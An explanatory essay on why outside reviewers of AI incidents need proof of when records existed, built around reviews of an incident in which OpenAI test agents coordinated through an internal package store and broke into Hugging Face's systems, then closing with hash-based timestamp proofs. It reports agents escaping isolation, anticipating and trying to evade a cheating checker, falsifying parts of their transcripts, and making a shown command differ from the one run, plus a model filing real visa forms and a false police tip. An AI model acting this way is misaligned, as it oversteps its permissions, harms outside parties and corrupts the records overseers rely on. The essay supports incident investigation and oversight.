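# Why independent review of AI incidents needs proof that evidence existed at a stated time

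## What separates evidence recorded during an AI incident from evidence assembled afterwards?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or comes close to causing it. The company or institute that ran the system (the producing organisation) usually holds nearly all the records of what happened, and outside reviewers see what it hands over, sometimes weeks later. Some of the records are contemporaneous, meaning they were made during the events they describe or very soon after. Others are assembled records, which somebody made later, honestly or not, by writing a summary, selecting the logs that seemed relevant or reconstructing the sequence of events from fragments.

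Reviewers can use both evidence recorded during an incident and evidence assembled afterwards, but they need to know which is which, and they can't reliably tell from the files alone. One proposed remedy is a timestamp proof, which shows that a particular file existed no later than a stated time and can be checked by an outsider without trusting whoever holds the file. Its usefulness depends on what reviewers are trying to find out and how a record could mislead them.

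### What counts as an incident, and who looks into it

"AI incident" has no settled definition, and Wei and Heim (2025) report in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that no consensus had emerged by July 2025. They define incidents by their effects, as events that caused real-world harm or could have but did not. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of voluntary practices for AI developers from the US federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, instead concerns "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions with software tools. A control incident need not affect anyone outside the company. The agencies do not treat the agent's actions as the primary cause of a control incident if an attacker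 secretly gave the agent its instructions.

A case from 2026 shows the difference. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them, so judged by its effects, the case is probably a near miss. Hoefer thinks it looks a lot like a control incident in the agencies' sense, because the model crossed from a test into a live government process without being told to.

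Whether an action was uninstructed depends on the exact instructions the agent had, so a reviewer needs the prompt used that day, not a later version. The agencies define a control near-miss as an occurrence that presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident. To judge foreseeability, reviewers must work out what people could have known beforehand, when they already know what happened.

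Staff at the organisation that produced the evidence are often the first to review it. Outsiders may also be brought in, as happened after agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings and worked with two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, on a third-party assessment. METR would like such access to become normal. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it has documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of test environments or faking results, and wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigations of the worst ones. Regulators, police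 forces and courts may later use the same records for different purposes. Everyone else mostly has public incident databases, which Wei and Heim find often lack the information needed to learn from an incident.

### The records

The transcript is the record closest to the agent. It is the stored text of one agent's run, including its reasoning and the commands it issued. The machine that executed the commands keeps a separate command log, which can be used to check the transcript. The two should match, but they don't always. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that some agents in the July incident found ways to make one command appear in the transcript while a different one ran.

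Infrastructure logs come from the servers, network gateways and storage systems around the agent. They record logins, connections and file changes, but not why the agent made them. Monitoring alerts come from software that checks agents for suspicious activity, and they help to establish what the organisation could have known and when. Staff messages (chat, email, tickets in a bug tracker) are the best evidence of what people did know and how they interpreted it. Later reports, such as timelines, root-cause analyses and public statements, are all assembled records.

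An assembled record can consist entirely of evidence recorded during the incident. A folder of transcripts that staff picked out by keyword search is an assembled record, even if every transcript in it is unaltered, because somebody chose what to include. So is a log export that covers only one server and one afternoon.

*Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, published in The Regulatory Review, proposes that organisations regularly practise reconstructing a single real case for an examiner. The case file would hold a timestamped trail of the input, the system's output, the action taken and any human edits. It would also identify the model version, instructions and settings in force at the time, the sources of the inputs that shaped the outcome, and the person responsible for review. The paper gives the example of an invented firm whose AI tool ranks a safety complaint as low priority.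 Asked why, the firm can produce an ethics statement and a governance chart but no timestamped record of the decision, so the inquiry has to rely on inference and narrative.

That list is sensible, but it doesn't specify whose clock supplies the timestamps. The federal guidance has a related gap. Hoefer notes that it calls for preserved evidence and tamper-resistant logs, but the organisation that administers a log may still be able to edit it, even if the log resists tampering by agents and intruders.

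### One note and four questions

In an invented case, an engineer at a producing organisation posts a note in the staff chat, dated 3 July. The engineer writes that agents in the overnight test run are asking for login details their tasks do not need, and that someone should look into it. Later that month, the agents use stolen login details to get into another company's systems. Outside reviewers begin work in August, and the organisation first shows them the note on 20 August.

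The reviewers have four things to settle about it, as they would about any record.

- *Did it exist by a given time?* The note certainly exists on 20 August, since the reviewers are reading it. They want to know whether it existed on 3 July, or at least before the break-in.
- *Has it changed since?* Perhaps the engineer did write something on 3 July, but it read "agents slow and a bit odd tonight", and the sentence about login details went in later. The property of not having changed since a given time is integrity.
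- *Is anything missing?* A colleague may have replied an hour later that this was a known bug. If the organisation produces the note without the reply, the note is authentic and the reviewers still get the wrong picture. Completeness is the property that nothing relevant is missing from the records produced.
- *Are its contents true?* The engineer may have misread a log. The agents may have needed the login details after all.

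The answers are mostly independent of each other, although a file that has not changed since 3 July must have existed on 3 July. An authentic, unaltered note from July can be mistaken, and a note typed in August can accurately describe what the engineer thought in July. In its own review, METR assessed the completeness of each body of data separately from its integrity, which is good practice because the remedies differ. Better logging might fix a gap in the data but would do little about an edit.

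The date matters because it can help or harm the organisation. A note from 3 July suggests that staff were paying attention, but also that the organisation had a warning and did not act on it in time. Hoefer observes that, in incident reports generally, a candid account of what engineers knew is valuable for preventing the next incident but could be just as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor who wants to establish what the company knew and when. In another incident Anthropic disclosed, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police learned of it in early October. If a staff message from August had mentioned the tip, the complaint would have been slow disclosure, which is more serious than slow detection. (Nothing suggests that such a message exists.) An organisation could therefore have a motive to backdate, postdate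 or lose a note.

The reviewers may not be able to tell from the file whether the engineer wrote the note in July or in August. Anyone can type "3 July" at the top of a note on any day. The operating system also attaches dates to the file, but it takes them from the computer's clock, which an administrator can set. A standard command on Linux and macOS can change a file's modification date to any date the user chooses. If the note is in a chat system, its date is stored in a database that the organisation may well run itself, along with the backups. Someone who copies an authentic July note into a folder for the reviewers may also accidentally give the copy an August date, making the note look newer than it is.

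So a July file and a competently made August file can be identical, down to the last character and the last date field. In terms of probability, what the reviewers learn by examining the file depends on a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{written in July} \mid \text{file})}{P(\text{written in August} \mid \text{file})} = \frac{P(\text{file} \mid \text{written in July})}{P(\text{file} \mid \text{written in August})} \times \frac{P(\text{written in July})}{P(\text{written in August})}$$

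If the file would look the same in both cases, the middle fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. A reviewer who thought there was a one in ten chance of backdating before opening the file should still think so after reading it closely. The reviewer's judgment then depends entirely on their prior opinion of the organisation, which puts an honest organisation with a poor reputation at a disadvantage.

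This is the worst case, and real forgers are often careless. Someone writing the note in August may mention a fact that nobody discovered until the 15th. Other messages may refer to the note, or omit it where a mention would be expected. Forging a whole conversation, with the matching server logs and backups, takes more access and probably more people, any of whom might reveal it. Reviewers should look for these traces, and a consistent set should raise their confidence. But the organisation holds the traces too, so they mainly indicate how much effort a deception would have taken. A copy held by someone outside the organisation would be a different kind of evidence, because the organisation could not alter it alone.

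### Honest people also get it wrong

Records made during an incident matter even when nobody is lying. People who know how an incident ended have trouble reconstructing how it looked while it was happening, and I think this is a stronger everyday reason for keeping such records than the risk of forgery.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this in 1975, and a medical-safety journal reprinted his paper as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). Students in Israel read passages of about 150 words on unfamiliar events, such as a war between British forces and the Gurkas of Nepal in 1814, or a patient's course of therapy. Each passage came with four possible outcomes. One group was not told the outcome. Four other groups read the same passage with a final sentence that presented one outcome as true. Each group got a different outcome, so three of the four received a false ending. Everyone then estimated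 from the passage how likely each outcome had been.

Across six versions of the experiment, Fischhoff made 24 comparisons between students who had read a given ending and students who had read none. In all 24, students who had read the ending rated it as more likely. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, and the odds of the reported outcome roughly doubled. The rises ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 points. In the largest, students without an ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. The proportional effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed improbable, which is a concern for anyone investigating strange accidents.

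Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. The war passage included the statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who were given no ending rated its relevance at 4.28 on a seven-point scale. The rating was 5.78 among those told that the British won and 4.11 among those told that the Gurkas won.

In a second experiment, 80 students read the endings and were told to answer as if they had not. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher on average than those of students who did not know the endings. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed the answers of other students. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points too high, so they attributed their own hindsight to people who could not have had it. The reduction from 10.8 points was not statistically significant in either experiment.

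The closest parallel to an incident review is a fourth study, which Fischhoff ran with Ruth Beyth. Just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, participants estimated the chances of events such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months later, they tried to remember their estimates. They remembered them as higher than they were for events they believed had happened, and lower for events they believed had not. Fischhoff and Beyth could detect these errors only because they had the original answers.

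These results come from students judging events in which they had no stake, and attempts to replicate them have had mixed success. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 study, two of which failed. Chen and colleagues (2021) reproduced the second experiment with 890 participants, but Seda and colleagues (2025) did not find the effect and concluded that the original replicates poorly. A reviewer therefore has some reason to distrust people's memories of what they foresaw, but no correction factor to apply to them.

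Suppose the engineer with the 3 July note is honest. In August a manager asks for a timeline of early warnings. The engineer searches several hundred messages from that week, most of them about slow servers and broken tests, and picks five that now look ominous. All five are authentic and unedited, but read in a row they look like a warning that any competent team would have heeded, because the timeline leaves out the other messages. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote of the attack on Pearl Harbor that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear". An engineer who sincerely remembers having been worried in July may also write up that worry in August and date the note July because that is when the worry occurred.

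### How courts have treated the difference

Courts faced this problem long before computers. US federal courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the trial and offered as proof that what it says is true, partly because the opposing side may be unable to cross-examine the person who made it. Business records are a major exception under Rule 803(6) of the U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence*. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information in it, "at or near the time" of the event. The organisation must have kept the record in the course of a regular activity and made such records as a regular practice of that activity. The record's custodian or another qualified witness must establish all this through testimony or a formal certificate. Even then, the court excludes the record if the opposing side shows that its source or preparation indicates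 that it is untrustworthy.

Under Rule 803(7), a party may use the absence of an entry to prove that something did not happen, but only if the organisation regularly kept records of that kind, which is a condition about completeness. Rule 801(d)(1)(B) lets a party answer a charge of recent fabrication with an earlier, consistent statement by the same witness. If the engineer testified to having raised the alarm in July and the other side called this a recent invention, the 3 July note would be the natural reply, and its value would depend almost entirely on its date.

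Timing alone was not enough in *Palmer v. Hoffman*, a 1943 U.S. Supreme Court case about a train that hit a car at a Massachusetts crossing on the night of 25 December 1940.

Hoffman was injured and his wife died. He sued for negligence, and the jury had to consider whether the crew had rung a bell, blown a whistle and kept a light burning at the front of the train. Two days after the accident, the train's engineer gave a signed statement to an assistant superintendent of the railroad and a representative of the state's Public Utilities Commission. He died before the trial, and the railroad offered the statement as a business record.

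The trial judge refused to admit the statement, and both higher courts agreed. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the railroad had not made it in the regular course of its business. The law then in force, an Act of 1936, accepted records made at the time of an event "or within a reasonable time thereafter", and the Court was willing to assume that the statement met this and every other condition. A railroad needs payrolls and bills of lading to run trains, but the Court wrote of accident statements that "their primary utility is in litigating, not in railroading." If such statements were admitted, it reasoned, any company could set up a regular system for recording its own version of accidents and use those versions as evidence. A state official's presence at the interview did not make the statement admissible, and he had taken only a minor part, according to the Second Circuit's opinion in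 *Hoffman v. Palmer* (1942).

A timestamp proof would not have helped the railroad, because the problem was the statement's purpose, not its date. Most records of an AI incident are easy to classify by purpose. Transcripts, infrastructure logs and monitoring alerts resemble the payrolls, because machines produce them every day whether or not anything goes wrong. A company's post-incident report resembles the engineer's statement, however soon it appears. The 3 July note is harder to classify. If staff routinely post such notes, it has some of the credibility of a routine record, but if it is the only one anybody ever wrote, a reviewer would want to know why. Incident reviewers are not courts and may read anything, including the company's own account. But a court has a custodian who must vouch for the record's date and an opponent who can challenge it, while reviewers who receive the note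 on 20 August may have only the organisation's word for when it was written.

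## What could outside reviewers verify about the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident?

Three outside reviewers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, arrived at OpenAI on the evening of 29 July 2026, sixteen days after its agents' attack on Hugging Face had ended. OpenAI had held almost everything they were about to read since the agents produced it. The reviewers' joint report, which METR published on 26 August, is probably the fullest public account of outsiders testing an AI company's incident records. The reviewers found good evidence that the records were consistent with each other and covered most of what the agents had done, but far less evidence of when the files were created or whether anyone had changed them before that evening.

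### The attack

In early July OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could hack. The research model powered about 95% of the agents later involved in the incident. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a string of text, called a flag, as proof. Some of the 898 tasks may be impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of them had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves.

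OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but on 8 July some of them discovered that they could leave one another messages in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages that they all used. About 1,200 agents joined this message board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to METR, the agents mainly hoped to find material there showing how an automated scorer worked, because they expected it to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. Stealing answers mattered less because they had already worked out how to generate the flags. OpenAI was not running any such check. Between 11 and 13 July, by OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 workers in Hugging Face's production dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories.

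Hugging Face disclosed the attack on Thursday 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, staff connected it to the attack on 20 July, and the company disclosed the connection the next day. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) noted on 24 July that neither company had given the date of the attack, although Hugging Face's post had said "earlier this week". OpenAI's later timeline puts the first command on Hugging Face's servers at 16:07 UTC on Saturday 11 July.

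OpenAI promised a technical report once its review was complete, but it did not have to let outsiders examine the incident. California's frontier AI law did not require the company to report the hack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, and Platformer describes the outside researchers' access as a further voluntary step.

### Six days at OpenAI

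The agreement of 29 July set seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour. METR had proposed questions close to the first six in an earlier post, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. OpenAI also chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. The reviewers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended or how good the company's own investigation was.

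The outside reviewers worked mainly from two datasets. The first was a copy of the message board, which OpenAI said it had made on 20 July. It held about 20 million files and directories, of which 1.2 million began with the two letters that agents put at the start of their messages. Most of those were fragments of larger files. METR sorted the 1.2 million into roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, and could not classify a small remainder. The second dataset was a set of agent transcripts, which kept growing.

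| Visit | Transcripts | How OpenAI selected them | Message-board data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Search for signs of the break-in | About 150,000 reconstructed entries, then the full 1.2 million late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | The same set | 1.2 million entries |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Added all ExploitGym runs of the two models, 7–13 July, that mentioned the main board | 1.2 million entries |

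The original plan was for one visit. The reviewers began a draft at OpenAI, received it at their own accounts on 1 August and submitted it that evening, warning that they could not draw confident conclusions. On 3 August they proposed a broader set of data but were willing to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose that course because assembling the rest would take substantial extra time, but invited them back to ask about the data they had. They sent a much longer version on 7 August. On 12 August OpenAI returned comments and redactions and invited them to a third visit with more transcripts.

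The last draft went back and forth from 19 to 24 August. METR and OpenAI published separate reports at the same time on 26 August. OpenAI had used METR's work for its report, but METR had not seen that report or agreed to confirm its contents.

### How much was missing

The reviewers had access to 285 transcripts on their second visit. To estimate what share of the attack these covered, they drew 100 messages at random from the message board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the reviewers could find the author of only three of those.

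With a sample of only 15, a result of three is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 48%. The result still suggested that the 285 transcripts held a minority of the activity, and OpenAI then repeated the test on a larger scale. It drew 2,000 messages, narrowed them to about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those to an author in the set. After allowing for authors that the search had missed, OpenAI estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity.

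OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for what it called "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps", such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems or of the vulnerabilities the agents used. Such a search finds agents that did what investigators already know about, but it can easily miss one that spent two days coordinating others. Mentions of the message board were also on the list of indicators, so the search must have required more than that one sign or covered fewer runs. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose the transcripts to mislead, and searching for signs of the break-in is the obvious place to start in an emergency. But the resulting record left out about 70% of the activity.

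The gap affected what the reviewers understood as well as how much they had read. They took PHASEONE, a word that kept appearing in the messages, for a phase in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was a name, usually of an agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to others. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes the Redwood reviewer, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the team's understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" during that visit.

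For the final set, OpenAI included every transcript from the test period that mentioned the main board, a simpler rule similar to one the reviewers had proposed. An outsider can understand this rule and see what it would leave out. The reviewers then repeated their test with 100 new messages. They found the exact action that had written 93 of them and the probable author of six more, but could not trace the last one. Some of the six were written after the author's transcript broke off, in one case about three and a half hours after. Others fell in stretches that were lost when the system returned an agent's working environment to an earlier state.

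METR concluded that the agents in its final set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. The first figure is slightly overconfident for a sample of 100, because a result at least as high as METR's would turn up about one time in 27 if the true share were only 95%. But the difference from the earlier set is too large for any plausible sampling error to explain.

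The test compares the transcripts with the board, so it cannot detect every omission. If an agent read messages but never wrote any, no message would lead the reviewers to its transcript. The test also would not reveal a message that had disappeared from the board before OpenAI copied it. The agents used other channels too. OpenAI estimated that the main board carried at least 95% of their unauthorised communication through Artifactory, and METR thought this was about right but did not investigate it carefully. Some agents exchanged files on outside services, which the copy could not capture.

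### Rebuilding the times

Investigators can't do much with a list of actions unless they know the order. Each transcript had an approximate start and end time, but the actions in it were not timestamped, and many agents ran for days. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the timestamps with the time and computing power available, so the reviewers reconstructed them.

They started from moments when an agent happened to learn the real time, for instance because it ran a command that prints the date or received a web page with a fresh date attached. Those moments served as fixed points. For an action between two fixed points, the reviewers assumed that every entry in the transcript took equally long. If entries $a$ and $b$ have known times $t_a$ and $t_b$, the estimate for entry $i$ between them is

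$$t_i = t_a + \frac{i-a}{b-a}\,(t_b - t_a)$$

Suppose an agent sees the clock at entry 40, at 14:00, and again at entry 60, at 14:10. Entry 50 is halfway between them, so the method puts it at 14:05. If entry 41 was a program that ran for nine minutes, entry 50 happened after 14:09. These errors are small when the fixed points are close together. For entries before the first fixed point or after the last, the reviewers either extended the nearby trend or used the approximate start and end times.

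To measure the error, they hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was about 12 seconds. Nine in ten estimates were within about a minute, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours, but the fifth worst was off by only about 20 minutes.

METR points out that these figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy. Fixed points tend to cluster, so a hidden one usually has close neighbours, and the method works best in those conditions. The trials provide little evidence about its accuracy over long stretches in which an agent never saw a clock, or at the beginnings and ends of transcripts, and METR expects some estimates in these places to be wrong by hours. One analysis placed an act of tampering before the message board existed, and METR suspects a mistake, possibly a bad time estimate.

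The reviewers therefore chose 20 actions, ten fixed points and ten in between, and asked OpenAI for their exact times. The fixed points proved accurate to within a few seconds and the others to within a few minutes. The check was sensible because OpenAI could not pick the easy cases. It also shows that exact times for at least some actions existed in another OpenAI system, although extracting them for every transcript would have taken too long.

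OpenAI's own report ends with a table of events timed to the minute, which can be compared with METR's report. The two agree closely on the attack. Both date the first disclosure of data from a Hugging Face server to about 04:40 UTC on 11 July, and the first command run on it to shortly after 16:00. They also agree that an agent found leaked Hugging Face credentials at about 09:40 on 10 July, although METR mentions two working credentials and OpenAI 14. But METR relied on both companies' timelines for some technical details of the attack, so the agreement isn't wholly independent.

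The OpenAI and METR reports differ by seven hours on when the message board began. OpenAI records the first message between agents on the rebuilt system at 16:01 UTC on 8 July, while METR dates the first message on the main board to about 23:00. They probably counted different things. According to METR, the agent that founded the board had been creating test entries for about seven hours before it wrote anything meant for others to read. Either time is defensible, but someone with only one of the reports would not know that the start could be dated differently.

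### Consistent since when?

The reviewers had shown that the messages, transcripts and clock readings agreed with one another, which is evidence against a large-scale forgery. When one agent wrote a message and others acted on it, they left traces in several transcripts as well as on the message board. To completely remove an agent whose behavior was embarrassing, someone would have had to delete its transcript and messages, find every other agent that had responded to it, and keep all the times in order. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (fragments of words). Rewriting that much text in a few weeks, while also dealing with a security emergency, would have been very hard, and keeping it secret would have been even harder.

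A small change would have been much easier. Agents posted messages to the board but usually not their private reasoning, so reviewers would have found no sign of an edit to a few lines of that reasoning. Two of the seven questions, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions, depended heavily on those lines.

No check of this kind can show that the files were the same in August as in July. Everything in the comparison came from OpenAI, including the 20 exact times. The reviewers could not search its systems directly and had to ask for data. They can vouch from their own experience that the first 80 transcripts existed by about 30 July, the full copy of the board by 31 July and the bulk of the transcripts by 15 August, five weeks after the attack began. For anything earlier, they relied on dates that OpenAI gave them or that its systems had recorded. One exception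 is the end of the attack, which Hugging Face's own records date to 13 July, matching the transcripts.

OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign of redaction. Neither report contains evidence that OpenAI altered a record, and the critics discussed below offer none. But the reviewers had little evidence from outside OpenAI to check its assurance against.

The agents, as well as the company, could have changed the files. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed, though every falsification it detected was small. In a report published the same day, OpenAI said that none of the agents' attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different logs or runs, but a reader of both reports cannot tell whether they do. METR could not raise the matter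 because it had not read OpenAI's report.

The message board might also have been altered. METR thought material changes unlikely but could not rule them out. It saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw one succeed, and it had no transcripts from the final week. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory on the morning of 13 July, and on 19 July they broke into the machines it ran on. OpenAI copied the board the next day. A copy lodged outside the company on the evening of 12 July would have removed most of this doubt. But OpenAI did not yet know that its agents had attacked anyone, so only a routine of sealing records every day would have produced such a copy.

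### The weeks before, and what staff knew

The review period agreed with OpenAI began on 26 June, but almost all the data dated from 7 July or later. Heavy agent activity had made Artifactory fail on 4 July, and staff found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it. On 6 July they switched to a fresh installation, which OpenAI says erased the messages on the old message board. This partly explains the gap. The reviewers saw only one transcript from before the switch and no board activity from 26 June to 6 July. OpenAI assured them that they were not missing any critical steps.

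That may well be right, because the rebuild closed the agents' earlier route and they had to find another. But some record of the earlier period evidently survived. OpenAI says it preserved the old installation's storage, and in its report it quotes a message that an agent left there on 12 May. OpenAI also says that the research model's agents had access to an earlier board during training, so that period is relevant to why they built a new one so quickly. The reviewers' scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training.

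The outside reviewers also did not examine what people at OpenAI had known. OpenAI discusses this fairly candidly in its own report. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The outage came a week later. OpenAI says that the existence of the board and the significance of the messages "were not apparent to leaders" responsible for incident response at that time, and concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to act sooner.

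Each of those statements presumably rests on alerts, tickets and chat messages, the real counterparts of the engineer's note of 3 July. OpenAI says it is still reviewing its response processes, but METR had agreed not to assess the company's investigation, so the public has only OpenAI's account of who knew what in June. The outside review was most thorough on the agents' conduct, where OpenAI had comparatively little reason to change a date, but neither METR nor Redwood tested the dates that could embarrass OpenAI's managers.

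### What OpenAI could remove

The terms let the reviewers describe the broad scope and conditions of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. When it did, the two sides tried to agree on wording to tell readers that something had been removed. In case they could not agree, the report opens with a statement by the reviewers on whether anything important was missing. In the published version, METR says that, apart from the redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing "important to our conclusions".

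Marking the cuts is useful because it gives readers the reviewers' own judgment of them. Some of the marked cuts limit what a reader can check. METR calculated that agents lost about 7.5% of their running time on the board when their working environments were reset, but it believes the true loss of activity was only 3–4%. OpenAI redacted the reasons for the lower figure and part of the method behind the higher one. The private version of the report had over 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so the reviewers paraphrased some of the others.

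OpenAI also commented on matters other than confidential information, and the reviewers changed the structure, emphasis and tone of some passages in response. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. In a footnote, METR says that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that it was conscious that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in next time. It says these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive conclusions.

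METR deserves credit for the disclosure, but readers can't tell which judgment calls it refers to. Choosing a softer adjective would do little harm, while deciding not to press for another data set could matter much more.

Three people could not read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. Even perfectly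 authentic transcripts would not have prevented these problems, because they arose when the agents read the transcripts.

### How people received the two reports

Jackson and Ford gave OpenAI credit for bringing in independent organisations, and called the reviewers some of the most respected people in their field. But they objected that a company with a great deal at stake had chosen the investigators and decided what they saw. They also pointed out that the reviewers could not test the research model that had powered most of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either.

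Readers on the forum LessWrong made similar complaints in replies to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the forum's copy of the METR report. One reader asked why nobody was investigating the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Another argued that a company that can redact a report and refuse access next time has too much influence for the report to count as independent. This reader wanted the kind of access given to the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the US. A third thought the report had clear limits but was "much better than just having a first party report."

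In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) compared the two documents and observed that OpenAI's 37-page report left out the prompt its researchers had given the agents. The report also contained no code and none of the more striking messages that staff had already shown at a security conference. Forlini wrote that OpenAI had asked the outside team to look only at 7 to 13 July, and some forum readers said the same. The formal review period began on 26 June, but the team had only one transcript from before the rebuild, so the description is nearly accurate.

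METR argues that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" for outside investigation, and it has a reasonable case. OpenAI let the reviewers in while its own investigation was still under way, gave them unedited reasoning from over a thousand transcripts, and had nine of its researchers answer their questions in some depth. Its response in August, when the reviewers suspected that their data was badly incomplete, is better evidence of good faith. OpenAI ran the test again with a larger sample, confirmed that the set it had supplied held only about 30% of the activity, and produced the rest.

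If OpenAI had chosen to publish after the second visit, the public would have received a report that was based on less than a third of the activity, with a caveat to that effect, and that still listed PHASEONE as a phase. The reviewers had no power to insist on a third visit. According to Jackson and Ford, Ajeya Cotra, one of the two reviewers from METR, wrote after publication that the world should not have to rely on companies volunteering their data or inviting investigators in.

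## How does a timestamp proof show that a record existed by a stated time?

To get a timestamp proof, an organisation computes a short code from a file and sends the code to somebody outside, who records when it arrived. If the organisation later produces a file that gives the same code, the file must have existed by the recorded time, because nobody knows how to construct a file that matches a code chosen in advance. No outsider has to see the file until a review begins. Anyone can repeat the calculation, so the reviewer mainly has to judge whether to trust whoever recorded the time.

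### Fixing the date of the 3 July note

The code is a hash, a short fingerprint of the file. SHA-256, a public procedure for computing hashes, produces a 32-byte hash whether the file is a one-line chat message or a transcript of several million words. The same file always produces the same hash, but changing one comma produces a completely different one.

The hash function must be collision-resistant, which means that nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash. Otherwise a company could prepare a reassuring note and an alarming one with the same hash, then decide later which to produce. The function must also be one-way, which means that nobody can feasibly work out the file from its hash. This lets the company hand over the hash without disclosing the file, although a short or predictable note needs extra protection against people who can guess its contents.

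The standard method of searching for a SHA-256 collision takes about $2^{128}$ attempts. A machine making a billion billion attempts a second would need roughly ten trillion years. Nobody has proved that no faster method exists, and researchers have found faster methods for some older hash functions.

Suppose that on the evening of 3 July the company computes the hash of the engineer's note about login details and sends the hash to an outsider, who files it with the date. The hash is now a commitment, because once the company shows the note, anyone can check it against the hash the outsider holds. On 20 August the reviewers receive the note, compute its hash themselves and compare it with the outsider's copy. If the hashes match, the note existed on 3 July in exactly its present wording, because adding the sentence about login details in August would have changed the hash.

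A successful check gives the reviewer evidence against backdating that reading the file could not. Suppose the reviewer who thought there was a one in ten chance of backdating also believes that a company with a backdated note would have a one in a thousand chance of obtaining a false commitment for 3 July. After a successful check, the odds of backdating fall to about 1 in 9,000, so the reviewer's conclusion depends much less on the company's reputation.

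A failed check is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the hash can change even when the words do not. This happens if staff export the note from the chat system as a PDF, or if a program changes how it stores line breaks. The company therefore has to keep the exact file that it hashed.

A successful check also gives only the latest date at which the note could have been written. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, explain that "a hash value must follow its associated document in time", but the document may be much older than the hash. A company could make its July warning look like an August one by waiting until August to lodge the hash. A record can be shown to be no older than a certain date only if it contains something nobody could have predicted, such as that day's closing share prices. The freshly dated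 web pages that METR used to time the agents' actions provide this kind of evidence.

### Why a company cannot date its own log

In many logs, each entry already includes the hash of the entry before it. A change to entry 40 alters its hash, which then no longer matches the copy in entry 41, so an intruder who edits only entry 40 will break the chain. But the log's owner can edit entry 40 and recompute every later hash in a few seconds, producing a chain as consistent as the original.

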